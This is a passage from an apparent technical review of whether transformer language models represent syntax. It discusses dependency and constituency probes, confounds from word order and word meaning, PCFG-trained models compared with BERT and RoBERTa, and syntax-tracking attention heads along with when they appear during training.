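By a stricter measure, the probe got the link, its direction and its type all correct for 70.2 per cent of words with BERT-large, 62.9 per cent with Llama-2-7B and 60.6 per cent with Mistral-7B. The UUAS was about the same as with the structural probe, so the extra training added labels to the tree but did not make its links more accurate.

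### Reading phrases from the states

Both of these probes recover dependency trees, while the probe for nonterminal ancestors in grammar-trained models recovers phrases. The closest equivalent for pretrained models comes from Vilares and colleagues (2020), who turned constituency parsing into a labelling task in *Parsing as Pretraining*. For each pair of neighbouring words, count the phrases that contain both, and note the name of the smallest one:

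```
pair              shared phrases    change    smallest shared phrase
The | keys              3             –               NP
keys | to               2            −1               NP
to | the                3            +1               PP
the | cabinet           4            +1               NP
cabinet | are           1            −3               S
are | rusty             2            +1               VP
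```

These counts are enough to rebuild the tree. The lowest count is between *cabinet* and *are*, so the sentence splits there first. Within *The keys to the cabinet*, the lowest count is between *keys* and *to*, which gives the next split, and the same step repeats within each smaller phrase. The probe predicts the change from the previous count rather than the count itself. This makes the task more local, since a phrase can look similar whether it is near the top of a tree or deep inside another phrase.

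Vilares and colleagues used a single layer to predict these labels from the word vectors. When training also adjusted BERT, F1 on the Penn Treebank reached 93.5. That figure shows how useful BERT is for building a parser, but it is not a probing result, because the training taught the network itself to parse. They also ran the experiment with the pretrained network frozen to test what pretraining alone produces.

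In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps and colleagues (2022) probed four pretrained transformers, including the BERT variant RoBERTa. They found that a linear probe could recover complete constituency trees, so phrases can be decoded from pretrained models, as they can from grammar-trained ones.

### Errors that follow word order

Most dependency links in English are short, so a probe can get many of them right by linking nearby words. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested how far the structural and Polar Probes depend on word proximity. They trained both probes on the same treebank and three models as before, then generated 80,000 sentences in which they could vary one property at a time.

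Adverbs can separate a subject from its verb, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*. When the verb was three words from its subject, the probes found the link between them about 40 percentage points less often. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. Depth in the tree also mattered, since links ten levels down in natural sentences were no easier to find with a trained probe than from the raw states.

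The probes also fail on sentences like the one about the keys. In *The mouse by the cat moves*, the Polar Probe tended to link *moves* to both *mouse* and *cat*. Because a tree cannot contain a loop, those two links rule out the correct one between the nouns. The probe often got the preposition's link wrong too. It made more errors when the nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb was ungrammatical. People make similar mistakes, but seldom in sentences this short. BERT-large, which has access to the words on both sides of each word, did somewhat better.

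The 2019 blog post had reported more favorable results. In four sentences with increasingly many nouns between subject and verb, the probe on BERT-large produced trees that kept the subject close to the verb. But even those trees had errors, such as attaching *the* to a verb.

It is hard to tell whether this error comes from the probe or the model. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join adjacent words, which biases the probe towards short links. The model might also encode syntax in a way that no single matrix can extract, or it might get the structure wrong. I suspect much of the error comes from the probe, because the same models usually make the verb agree with its subject.

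Vigneaux and colleagues scored the probe separately on each of 42 types of relation. It did best on fixed expressions, such as *as well as*, and on passive auxiliaries, such as *was* in *was eaten*. Adverbial clauses were among the worst. In *the cookies burned because I forgot them*, for example, the probe has to link *burned* to *forgot*. Frequency does not explain the gap, because their development set had 286 passive auxiliaries and 293 adverbial clauses.

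Distance explains much of it. In a regression across the relations for BERT-base, doubling the typical distance between the two words lowered recovery by about 17 percentage points. The variety of head words also mattered. Vigneaux and colleagues measured it with a form of entropy that takes similarity into account:

```
H  =  − sum over x of  p(x) × log₂ ( sum over y of  Z(x, y) × p(y) )
```

p(x) is the share of a relation's links in which x is the head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words, between 0 and 1. If a relation has two equally common heads with nothing in common, H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, H is only 0.15. Each additional bit lowered recovery by about eight points.

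Together with the spread of distances, these two factors accounted for 74 per cent of the variation between relations in BERT-base, and for 61 to 75 per cent in the other four models. Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that the models' representation of syntax is less abstract than a linguist's, because a fully abstract "subject of" relation should not depend on which words fill it. That is plausible, but the probe could also produce this result, because it has to use one matrix for every word in the language, which makes a relation with very diverse heads harder to fit.

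They also probed a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with their words in random order. Its best UUAS was 9.3, and distance no longer had any effect on recovery. This suggests that the probe cannot build trees from word co-occurrence alone. But the score is well below the 26.8 that Hewitt and Manning got from word vectors with no context, so the shuffled training may have damaged the states in other ways.

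### Nonsense words and swapped phrases

Word meaning offers another shortcut. Anyone who knows what *chef*, *soup* and *cook* mean can guess how they relate without parsing the sentence. To test for this, *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) replaced the content words of sentences with invented words that look English and kept the grammatical words. The sentence about the keys, for example, might become *The dorfs to the plimmet are snorky*. A reader can still parse this, but gets no help from the meaning.

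Maudslay and Cotterell trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences and tested them on nonsense sentences, using BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Every combination of probe and model did worse on the nonsense sentences than on ordinary ones. One of the probes lost 15.4 UUAS points on average. For BERT, the lead over the baseline shrank by 53 per cent with one of the probes. In most cases the probes still beat the baselines.

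So a large part of the original result may have depended on familiar words, but the probe was not necessarily using meaning instead of syntax. BERT's vocabulary has no entry for *plimmet*, so the model splits it into fragments that rarely appeared together in its training text. If this worsens the model's representation of the whole sentence, the probe will do worse even if it uses only syntax.

Arps and colleagues avoided this problem by using real words. They randomly swapped phrases between sentences in the Penn Treebank while preserving the syntactic structure, which produced grammatical but nonsensical sentences. Their constituency probes still performed well on all four models. Consistent with this, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that in ordinary text, a word's predictability in context had little effect on whether the probes linked it correctly. Together, the three studies suggest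 that the states contain syntactic structure that doesn't depend on a sensible meaning, but that scores on ordinary text exaggerate how much of it a probe can extract.

### Looking for structure that the annotation leaves out

A probe trained on Universal Dependencies learns to find what the annotators marked. Chen and Chin tried to get more out of it by comparing word pairs that should be the same distance apart in the annotation. They wrote 1,000 sets of three questions like these:

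```
bare          What did she see him eat?
infinitive    What did she expect him to eat?
finite        What did she think he ate?
```

In their analysis, one link separates the pronoun from the verb in every version, whether the pair is *him* and *eat* or *he* and *ate*. If the probe measured only annotated links, its distances should be equal too. Instead, the distance was smallest in the finite version, larger in the bare version and largest in the infinitive. This order held in most layers of all 13 models, with differences typically of 0.1 to 0.3 on a distance of 2 to 3.

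The extra word *to* could explain the longer distance in the infinitive, but not the shorter one in the finite version. Chen and Chin's explanation comes from Minimalism, a theory of grammar in which sentences are built in stages called phases. A finite clause is a phase, and they propose that a model represents words in the same phase as closer together.

The difference between subject and verb may instead come from annotation conventions. Universal Dependencies commonly treats *him* as the object of the main verb in sentences like the first two, which puts it two links from *eat*. In *What did she think he ate?*, *he* can only be the subject of *ate*, one link away. If the probe's training data follow that convention, the probe learned to produce a shorter distance in the finite version. Chen and Chin checked that the distances were equal, but they used an automatic parser whose conventions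 may differ from the treebank's.

Their other tests are inconclusive. When they used *expect* as the main verb in both the finite and the infinitive versions, the infinitive still had the longer distance in every model. But an effect of the word *to* would produce the same result, and the finite distance was no longer reliably shorter than the bare one, since it was slightly longer in four of the 13 models.

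They also replaced the hidden state of the main verb with its state from another version of the sentence, leaving the words unchanged. In 8 of the 13 models, all the distances changed in the predicted directions. For instance, giving *expect* the state of *think* brought *him* and *eat* closer together. This shows that the later states depend on the main verb, but it fits either explanation, because *think* cannot take *him* as its object.

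The result that best supports Chen and Chin is for a different pair, *what* and the embedded subject. The distance between them was largest in the finite version in all 13 models. The object convention would predict the opposite, since it makes that path shorter in the finite version.

### The literature as a whole

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, collected up to July 2025. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85 per cent reported recovering syntactic information. Some of this success probably reflects publication bias, since a probe that finds nothing makes a less attractive paper. In the 56 studies that compared layers, the middle layers most often gave the best results, as they did for the structural probe.

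These studies cover a narrow range of models and languages. BERT alone accounts for 30 per cent of the results in the review, and BERT with its variants for 58 per cent. English is the only language in 69 per cent of the articles. The reliance on BERT, a masked model, complicates the comparison with grammar-trained models, because the fullest evidence that those store a parse tree comes from autoregressive networks. The masked model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on grammars encoded the largest phrases much less well.

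Graichen and colleagues also compared the probing results with behavioural tests. One of these, BLiMP, uses pairs of English sentences in which only one is grammatical, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. At least half of the models scored above 85 per cent in every category of agreement, but the typical score was below 75 per cent for several phenomena that also involve meaning, such as quantifiers and what a pronoun can refer to. Probing studies showed no comparable difference between phenomena. A probe can apparently succeed about as often on constructions that models handle badly as on those they handle well, so it is a poor guide to what a model does with syntax. Only 19 per cent of the studies tested this by intervening on a model.

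## Do the two kinds of model look alike under the same probe?

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, came closest to a direct comparison. They fitted a PCFG to English, trained masked models on text generated from it, and probed those models with a method that other researchers had used on BERT. They did not run their own probe on a model trained on natural text, so the comparison relies on scores from other papers, which used different test sentences and scoring rules. Allowing for that, the two kinds of model look fairly similar. Probes find short phrases well in both, and longer phrases less well.

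### A model trained on imitation English

The grammar came from the Penn Treebank and has about 1,600 nonterminals, compared with 16 in cfg3f. Like any PCFG, it generates each word from its place in the tree, regardless of the other words, so it could well produce *The cabinet eats the keys*. Zhao and colleagues generated ten million sentences, averaging 25 words, and trained networks with RoBERTa's architecture from scratch to fill in masked words. Their standard network has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

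Their probe uses the tree encoding that Vilares and colleagues applied to BERT, but it predicts only the changes in the number of shared phrases and leaves out the phrase names. For each word it reads the word's own state and the state of a marker at the end of the sentence. Zhao and colleagues tried a linear probe and a two-layer probe with 16 hidden units, in three settings:

- **Grammar text:** they trained the probe on 10,000 generated sentences and tested it on 2,000 others.
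- **Treebank:** they trained it on 10,000 Penn Treebank sentences and tested it on another section of the treebank.
- **Transfer:** they trained it on the generated sentences and tested it on the treebank.

All three settings probe the same grammar-trained network. These are the unlabelled F1 scores, averaged over sentences:

| Source of the tree | Grammar text | Treebank | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
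| Linear probe, best layer | 71.3 | 69.3 | 64.3 |
| Two-layer probe, best layer | 73.7 | 71.3 | 67.0 |
| Word vectors without context | 39.1 | 39.3 | 33.3 |
| Vectors of three neighbouring words | 62.7 | 63.9 | 57.0 |
| Right-branching tree | – | below 40 | below 40 |
| Inside-outside algorithm | 81.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

The inside-outside algorithm had the grammar's actual rules and probabilities, yet it scored only 81.6 on the grammar's own text. Many of those sentences have several plausible trees, and the words do not settle which one generated the sentence. So 73.7 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. (Zhao and colleagues also list 81.6 for the transfer setting, but its test sentences come from the treebank, where the algorithm scored 78.8.)

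Local word order alone can account for much of the probe's success. On grammar text, the two-layer probe scores about 35 points higher at its best layer than single word vectors do. The vectors of three neighbouring words, taken before the network's first layer, already provide about two-thirds of that gain. Zhao and colleagues point out that F1 counts every phrase equally and that most phrases are short, so a method that gets only the short ones right can still score well. Making the network deeper helped, but adding layers beyond three made little difference. With the two-layer probe, a one-layer network scored 64.8 on grammar text and a three-layer network scored 72.6, only a point below the 12-layer one.

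They also ran a control task, which gave every word a random label of −1, 0 or 1. On the treebank, the linear probe at layer 6 predicted 80.3 per cent of the real labels and 60.8 per cent of the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 19.5 points. The two-layer probe was slightly more accurate on the real labels, at 81.5 per cent, but its selectivity was only 16.2 points. On word vectors without context, both probes predicted the random labels better than the real ones, because these vectors identify the word and so make random labels easy to memorise.

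### Probabilities of spans

A tree is only the end product of parsing. To look for something closer to the computation, Zhao and colleagues trained probes to predict how probable it is that a span forms a phrase, given the whole sentence. They took the probability for the span's likeliest nonterminal, as computed by the inside-outside algorithm, and divided it by the highest such value in the sentence. The probe reads the last-layer states at the two ends of the span. These are the correlations between predicted and true values on the treebank, with the selectivity of each probe:

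| Words in span | Linear probe | Selectivity | Two-layer probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

The control assigns a random number to each pair of end words. For ten-word spans, the linear probe fits those random numbers better than the real probabilities. The two-layer probe scores 0.77 on the real probabilities, but it also scores 0.68 on the control. The evidence is therefore good for short spans but weak for long ones. Encouragingly, a two-layer probe trained on generated sentences did almost as well on the treebank as on other generated sentences.

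Even the high correlations do not show that the network runs the inside-outside algorithm. The probabilities that Zhao and colleagues used already combine the inside and outside passes, so a network that found the tree in some other way could score just as well. For example, *The keys to the cabinet are rusty* has a single tree under the toy grammar from the first section, so its six phrases have probability 1 and every other span has probability 0. Predicting these values is the same task as predicting the tree. The inside pass alone would also give *the cabinet are rusty* a positive value, but the outside pass would then rule out that phrase. A probe for the inside values could test whether the network represents that positive value.

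Their rank correlations, which compare only the order of the values, show a similar pattern. For the two-layer probe, the rank correlation was 0.71 for two-word spans and 0.43 for ten-word spans. The probe mainly separates likely phrases from everything else, and it poorly ranks the spans with probabilities near zero, which are the majority.

Zhao and colleagues proved that a transformer can run the algorithm, but their construction needs roughly two layers per word, or about 50 for an average sentence. A trained network with three layers gave nearly the same trees as one with 12, so it must be doing something different or much more compressed. Its attention also differed from the construction, where each layer handles spans of one length, because the trained heads within a layer covered many distances. Zhao and colleagues accept that the network may use a quite different mechanism whose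 states happen to contain the span probabilities.

### Beside BERT and RoBERTa

For models trained on natural text, Zhao and colleagues cite two scores. Vilares and colleagues got 78.2 from BERT with its weights frozen, and Arps and colleagues got 82.6 from RoBERTa. The grammar-trained network's 69.3 looks clearly worse, but the three experiments differ in almost every detail:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Vilares and colleagues | Arps and colleagues |
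|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | generated from a PCFG | natural | natural |
| Linear probe's F1 | 69.3 | 78.2 | 82.6 |
| Phrase names count | no | yes | yes |
| Treebank test sentences | section 22 | test set | development set |
| Probe reads | a word and the end marker | one word | two neighbouring words |
| Layers | best one | last one | every third one |

Some of these differences make the gap look smaller than it is. BERT's 78.2 is a labelled score, which is stricter, so its unlabelled score would be at least that high. The grammar-trained network's 69.3 is an average of sentence scores, whereas the standard scoring program, whose settings Vilares and colleagues used, pools the phrases of all sentences. With pooling, the grammar-trained network scores 65.0, 13 points below BERT.

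Other differences favour the natural-text models. Arps and colleagues trained their probe on 38,000 sentences, nearly four times as many as Zhao and colleagues used, and removed punctuation. Their probe also had a higher baseline, scoring 51.4 on a BERT with random weights in its layers, compared with the 39.3 that Zhao and colleagues got from word vectors without context. Still, the choice of probe probably explains only a small part of the gap, since Arps and colleagues got 80.4 on BERT, only 2.2 points more than Vilares and colleagues did.

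Word meaning could explain some of the rest, since a model can learn which words go together from natural text but can learn little of this from PCFG text. Arps and colleagues tested how much their probe relied on meaning by replacing two-thirds of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical context. RoBERTa's score fell from 82.6 to 72.8, a drop nearly as large as the gap. But the randomised BERT's score also fell, from 51.4 to 44.7, so RoBERTa's lead shrank by only about three points. Some of the new sentences were ungrammatical, containing sequences such as *did rejected*. Meaning seems to raise RoBERTa's score, but probably by less than ten points.

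More training data is a less convincing explanation. The grammar-trained network was trained on roughly a tenth as much text as Zhao and colleagues report for the original RoBERTa, but its loss had levelled off, and doubling the number of heads did not improve the trees. The kind of text may matter more, because in the treebank setting the network has to process real English after training only on generated sentences, while BERT and RoBERTa were trained on real English.

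The linear probe seems to miss little structure that a slightly stronger one would find, since the two-layer probe scores only two points higher on the treebank. A much larger probe might find more, but it would also be better at memorising.

The best attainable score also differs. On grammar text, the linear probe's pooled F1 was 63.0, which is 88 per cent of the inside-outside algorithm's 71.7. BERT's 78.2 is 82 per cent of the 95.8 that the best treebank parsers had reached when Vilares and colleagues wrote. By this measure the grammar-trained network is not behind BERT, though the comparison is crude because one pair of scores is unlabelled and the other labelled.

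Phrase length also has a similar effect on both kinds of model. Zhao and colleagues note that in the BERT results, F1 was over 80 for phrases of two words, under 70 for five and under 60 for ten. Their own correlations also fall as spans get longer.

### Why most other scores cannot be compared

Allen-Zhu and Li report 94 per cent accuracy for some ancestor labels, but this does not show that grammar-trained models parse better than models with a UUAS of 82 or an F1 of 71, because the three scores measure different things. In the nine-token example from cfg3f, the smallest phrases are 1 2, 3 1 1, 3 3 and 1 2. If a probe's only mistake is to assign the eighth token to the N9 before it rather than to the final N8, it labels eight of nine tokens correctly, or 89 per cent, but gets two of the four phrases wrong.

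Dependency scores also leave out much of the phrase structure. Arps and colleagues found that only 54 per cent of the phrases in the Penn Treebank's constituency trees appear in the dependency versions. A structural probe could therefore recover every dependency link without showing that the model represents the other phrases.

The probes also differ greatly in their inputs and training data. Allen-Zhu and Li's probe combines states from the whole string and was trained on 1.8 million windows of up to 512 tokens. Zhao and colleagues gave their probe two states per word and trained it on 10,000 sentences. Finally, a cfg3f string nearly always has one correct tree, so a perfect score is possible in principle, whereas even the inside-outside algorithm scores only 81.6 on the imitation English. Networks that parse equally well could therefore get near-perfect scores on cfg3f and moderate scores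 on the imitation English.

### Do masked models miss the largest phrases?

Later papers have cited both studies for the same claim. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) credits them with showing that transformers approximately implement the inside algorithm. *How transformers learn structured data* (2024) cites both as evidence about models that predict masked symbols. But Allen-Zhu and Li based their conclusion on autoregressive models and reported that DeBERTa, their masked model, learned the largest phrases poorly. Zhao and colleagues found span probabilities in masked models, which seems to contradict the DeBERTa result.

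Most of the disagreement between the two studies disappears when we compare phrase sizes. In cfg3f, DeBERTa did well on level-5 phrases, which have 4 to 9 tokens, and level-4 phrases, which have 8 to 27. Its accuracy fell at level 3, where phrases have 16 to 81 tokens, and at level 2, where they have 32 to 243. The longest spans in Zhao and colleagues' probability tests have ten words. The two studies agree at the lengths they both examined.

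One might still suppose that masked models fail on deep grammars and succeed on shallow ones. Allen-Zhu and Li's other grammars allow a partial test, because all of them have seven levels. These are the whole-string probe's accuracies for the five hard ones, for DeBERTa and the GPT model with relative positions:

| Grammar | Rules per nonterminal | Median length | DeBERTa, levels 3 and 2 | GPT, levels 3 and 2 |
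|---|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 2 | 278 | 99.7, 99.9 | 100, 100 |
| cfg3i | 2 | 307 | 99.2, 99.4 | 99.2, 99.7 |
| cfg3h | 2–3 | 238 | 99.7, 100 | 99.0, 100 |
| cfg3g | 3 | 258 | 85.6, 90.5 | 97.2, 99.0 |
| cfg3f | 3–4 | 247 | 84.0, 77.5 | 92.9, 93.5 |

DeBERTa also scored at least 99.8 at these levels on the two easy grammars, cfg3b and cfg3i, so depth alone cannot explain its failures. String length cannot explain them either, because these two grammars produce longer strings than cfg3f. The two grammars it failed on have the most rules per nonterminal, which makes them more ambiguous. Depth might still matter in combination with ambiguity, but testing that would require an equally ambiguous grammar with fewer levels.

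The table also weakens Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation that masked models can predict most masked tokens from nearby ones. That should be true of cfg3b too, yet DeBERTa's states encode that grammar's largest phrases almost perfectly. Perhaps the probe can infer a large phrase from the smaller ones inside it, which would be easier when each symbol has only two rules, as in cfg3b.

Another possibility is that DeBERTa needed more training. Parley argues that more rules per symbol weaken the correlations a network learns from, so the network needs more data. DeBERTa also had fewer predictions to learn from, because in masked training it predicted only 15 per cent of the tokens, while the GPT models predicted all of them. After 37,500 of its 100,000 training steps, the original GPT-2 design had reached 81.2 per cent at level 3 and 77.9 per cent at level 2 on cfg3f. DeBERTa's final scores are close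 to these, so it may have been learning the same structure more slowly.

Other experiments suggest that masked training can teach a model the structure of a tree all the way to the top. In *How transformers learn structured data*, masked models trained on trees of a fixed shape learned longer-range correlations one level at a time and approached exact inference. However, because the shape was fixed, these models didn't have to find where phrases begin and end, and finding those boundaries is what makes cfg3f hard.

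In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) compared the two training objectives on a grammar much closer to English, with sentences of 6 to 25 words. They calculated the exact probability of each word under the grammar, and the autoregressive models matched it more closely than the masked ones. However, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that a DeBERTa model trained on text from a PCFG aligned closely with the true probabilities. Masked training seems able to capture large phrases but less effective for learning a grammar.

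### What a matched experiment would need

The easiest improvement would be to run Zhao and colleagues' probe, unchanged, on the published RoBERTa model. They tested a grammar-trained network on both generated and natural sentences. Testing RoBERTa on the same two sets would remove the differences in scoring, though RoBERTa would still have been trained on far more text.

A better experiment would also control the training. Jumelet and Zuidema have already built most of what it requires. They derived a PCFG with about 2.5 million rules from 500,000 automatically parsed book sentences, then used it to generate 7.5 million sentences. They trained small networks of five designs, three masked and two autoregressive, on that output.

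To compare trees, researchers could train pairs of networks with the same design, vocabulary and number of training words, differing only in whether the text comes from the books or from the grammar. Training from several random starting points would show how much results vary between runs, and an untrained copy would provide the baseline. Researchers would then use the same probe on every network, with the same test sentences of both kinds. They would break the scores down by phrase length and compare them with the best attainable score on each kind of text. The reference trees for the book sentences would need checking by hand, because an automatic parser produced them.

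The results could separate the explanations for the gap. If the natural-text network scored higher only on natural sentences, the likely causes would be word meaning and familiarity with real English. Replacing words, as Arps and colleagues did, would help distinguish them. If it also scored higher on generated sentences, it would probably have learned something more general about phrases. If the gap disappeared once both networks had the same amount of text and the same probe, the difference between 69.3 and 78.2 would be weak evidence of how either kind of model represents a sentence.

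## Do pretrained models have attention heads that do the same job?

Probe scores show what a network's states contain, but not how the information got there. Only attention heads move information between words, so they are the natural place to look for a shared mechanism. The boundary-linking heads of grammar-trained models connect the ends of adjacent phrases. In pretrained models, researchers have mostly looked for syntax heads, whose strongest links match a grammatical relation such as verb to object. Although these definitions differ, the two kinds of head could make many of the same links in an ordinary English sentence.

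### Heads that match grammatical relations

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested all 144 heads of BERT-base on Penn Treebank sentences without training a probe. To find a head for objects, for example, they checked how often each head's largest attention weight from an object went to its verb. They also checked the other direction, from verb to object. Many relations tend to span a consistent distance, so their baseline always picks the word at the best fixed offset for each relation, which for objects is two places to the left.

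Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, did much the same with BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which have 384 heads each. They used a different treebank and ignored the direction of each link, so their scores have their own baseline. These are the accuracies of the best head for each relation:

| Relation | BERT-base | Fixed offset | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Fixed offset |
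|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 |
| Object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 |

The object head is the most impressive. Picking the best of 144 heads inflates its score a little, but not enough to explain its 47-point lead over guessing from position alone. For adjectives and adverbs, such guessing does nearly as well as the best head. A BERT-large with random weights scored no higher than 23 per cent on any relation that Htut and colleagues tested.

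A fixed offset is a rather weak baseline, though. In *the rusty old keys*, the noun comes three words after *the*, so the baseline misses it. A head that always attended from *the* to the next noun would find it without using phrase structure. Some of the lead over the baseline for determiners could therefore come from word class.

RoBERTa's heads score lower than BERT-large's on every relation in the table. But Arps and colleagues found that a linear probe recovered slightly better constituency trees from RoBERTa than from BERT. This is only weak evidence that trees are no harder to decode from a model with less accurate syntax heads, because the two comparisons used different treebanks and kinds of tree.

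No single attention head covers all of syntax. The best one in BERT-base found the correct head word for 34.5 per cent of words, compared with 26.3 per cent for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues built a full tree from each attention head's weights, and these trees were hardly better than right-branching ones. Attention heads do much better in combination. Clark and colleagues trained a small probe that weights all the attention heads according to the two words being compared, and it found the correct head word 77 per cent of the time. The same probe scored lower on a BERT whose layers had random weights, so the word identities it received do not explain the whole score.

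### Heads that survive pruning

A head can match a grammatical relation without being useful to the model. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested usefulness in translation models, which are not language models but have similar attention heads. They studied the 48 heads in the encoder, the half of the model that processes the English source sentence. Some heads almost always attended to a neighbouring word, some matched a grammatical relation at least 10 per cent more often than a positional baseline, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words.

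They then multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates. Each gate ended up either fully open or fully shut, which left a model with fewer heads. An English–Russian model that kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. With 17 heads left, the model still had every type of specialised head, including those for subjects and objects.

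This is good evidence that syntactic attention helps with translation. It doesn't show that the original syntax heads were necessary, because the encoder kept learning while it lost heads, and some of the positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well.

The training data also affected which relations the heads tracked. The best verb-to-subject head was right 77 per cent of the time on film subtitles, against a baseline of 45 per cent, and 45 per cent of the time on the other dataset, against a baseline of 35 per cent. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because the subtitles have many more subjects such as *I* and *you*, so the model has to identify the subject to choose the right Russian verb ending. If they are right, syntax heads develop when they help with the training task, and they may help more with translation than with predicting English words.

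### When syntactic attention appears

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-base from scratch on Wikipedia and books. At each checkpoint they chose the best attention head for each syntactic relation and measured how many words' syntactic parents these heads found, which gave a score for syntactic attention. The model's loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this fall, after roughly 2.6 billion tokens, and then levelled off. Soon afterwards, accuracy on the grammar test BLiMP rose sharply. All three training runs followed this order.

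The order alone does not show that the heads caused the improvement, so they also changed the training. They ran an automatic parser on the training text and added a term to the loss:

```
loss     =  word-prediction loss  +  λ × sum of γ(i, j) over all linked words i and j
γ(i, j)  =  largest weight from i to j in any head  +  largest weight from j to i in any head
```

A positive λ penalises attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative one rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs:

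| Syntactic attention during training | Word-prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 |

The penalty lowered BLiMP accuracy by roughly seven points, with standard errors of two to three points. The model's getting worse overall is probably not the main reason for the drop, because rewarding syntactic attention raised the loss even more and left BLiMP accuracy unchanged.

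Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. That seems too strong, because the penalised model still scored 67, when guessing would give 50. The model could also have avoided the penalty, which applies to the largest weight in any head, by spreading its attention over many words and extracting the relevant information later, as the uniform-attention model did on artificial grammars. The penalty may also have done harm unrelated to syntax, because many linked words are neighbours and attention to neighbours is useful for other reasons. The main experiments had no control that penalised attention between unlinked words at the same distances.

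Across 25 normally trained BERT models that differed only in their random seed, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of syntactic attention and grammatical ability. Perhaps a model needs a certain amount of syntactic attention early in training, and any more makes no difference.

The timing of the penalty also mattered. Under the penalty, the loss had its own sharp drop at about 6,000 steps, which the researchers attribute to a different strategy for predicting words. Lifting the penalty before this drop let syntactic attention develop and briefly made the model better than normal, though the advantage faded with longer training. When the penalty was lifted much later, the sudden rise in syntactic attention did not occur.

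The same sequence occurs in models that predict the next word. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) is mainly about how well models predict human reading times, but it also reports that syntactic attention rose suddenly in three Pythia models at about 512 million tokens, and that BLiMP accuracy began to climb immediately afterwards. In small GPT-2 models that Aoyama and Wilcox trained themselves, the rise came between 16 and 64 million tokens. The onset depends on the number of training updates as well as the number of tokens, so these figures are hard to compare with BERT's. When they penalised syntactic attention in a two-layer GPT-2, BLiMP accuracy fell, and it fell further with a stronger penalty, which makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to BERT.

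Models also need enough different text to develop syntax heads. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained a four-layer BERT repeatedly on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens. With the smallest sets, the model overfitted before any syntactic attention appeared. Above a certain set size, syntactic attention appeared abruptly, and this threshold was the same for the four most frequent relations, including determiners and subjects. This looks different from the grammar-trained models, where small phrases became decodable well before large ones. But three of those four relations join words within a short phrase, so longer relations might still need more text. The comparison is also indirect, because the BERT study varied the amount of data and measured attention heads, while the grammar-trained results tracked training time and used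 probes.

BLiMP covers many constructions, and a sudden rise in the overall score can hide differences between them. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measures attention from the critical word in a BLiMP sentence to the earlier word that determines its form. Around the time a model masters a construction, this attention changes mostly in a few heads, and these heads differ between constructions.

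### Do trained models still depend on these heads?

A head that matters during training could be redundant by the end. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested this in GPT-2 on four heads that earlier work had identified as attending from verbs to their subjects. They used 48 sentences that began like *The woman by the window is*. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to *window*. If GPT-2 relied on these heads to identify the subject, it should then have preferred continuations that describe a window, such as *dusty*, to ones that describe a woman, such as *amused*.

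They measured the preference on a scale where 1 matches GPT-2's behaviour after *The woman is* and 0 matches its behaviour after *The window is*. Suppose that, choosing only between the two words, GPT-2 gives *amused* a probability of 0.9 after *The woman is* and 0.1 after *The window is*. A probability of 0.5 after the full sentence would then score 0.5, because it is halfway between 0.1 and 0.9.

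The average preference fell from 0.94 to 0.72 after the intervention, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the woman as the subject. Redirecting the syntax heads did not change the preference significantly more than redirecting four random heads. It did have a significantly larger effect on a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words.

Timkey and Linzen suggest that the same information may be available elsewhere in the network, or that the heads are left over from an earlier stage of training. The second idea fits the results of Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026). *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* found that two heads in a Pythia model controlled subject-verb agreement early in training and a different head did later.

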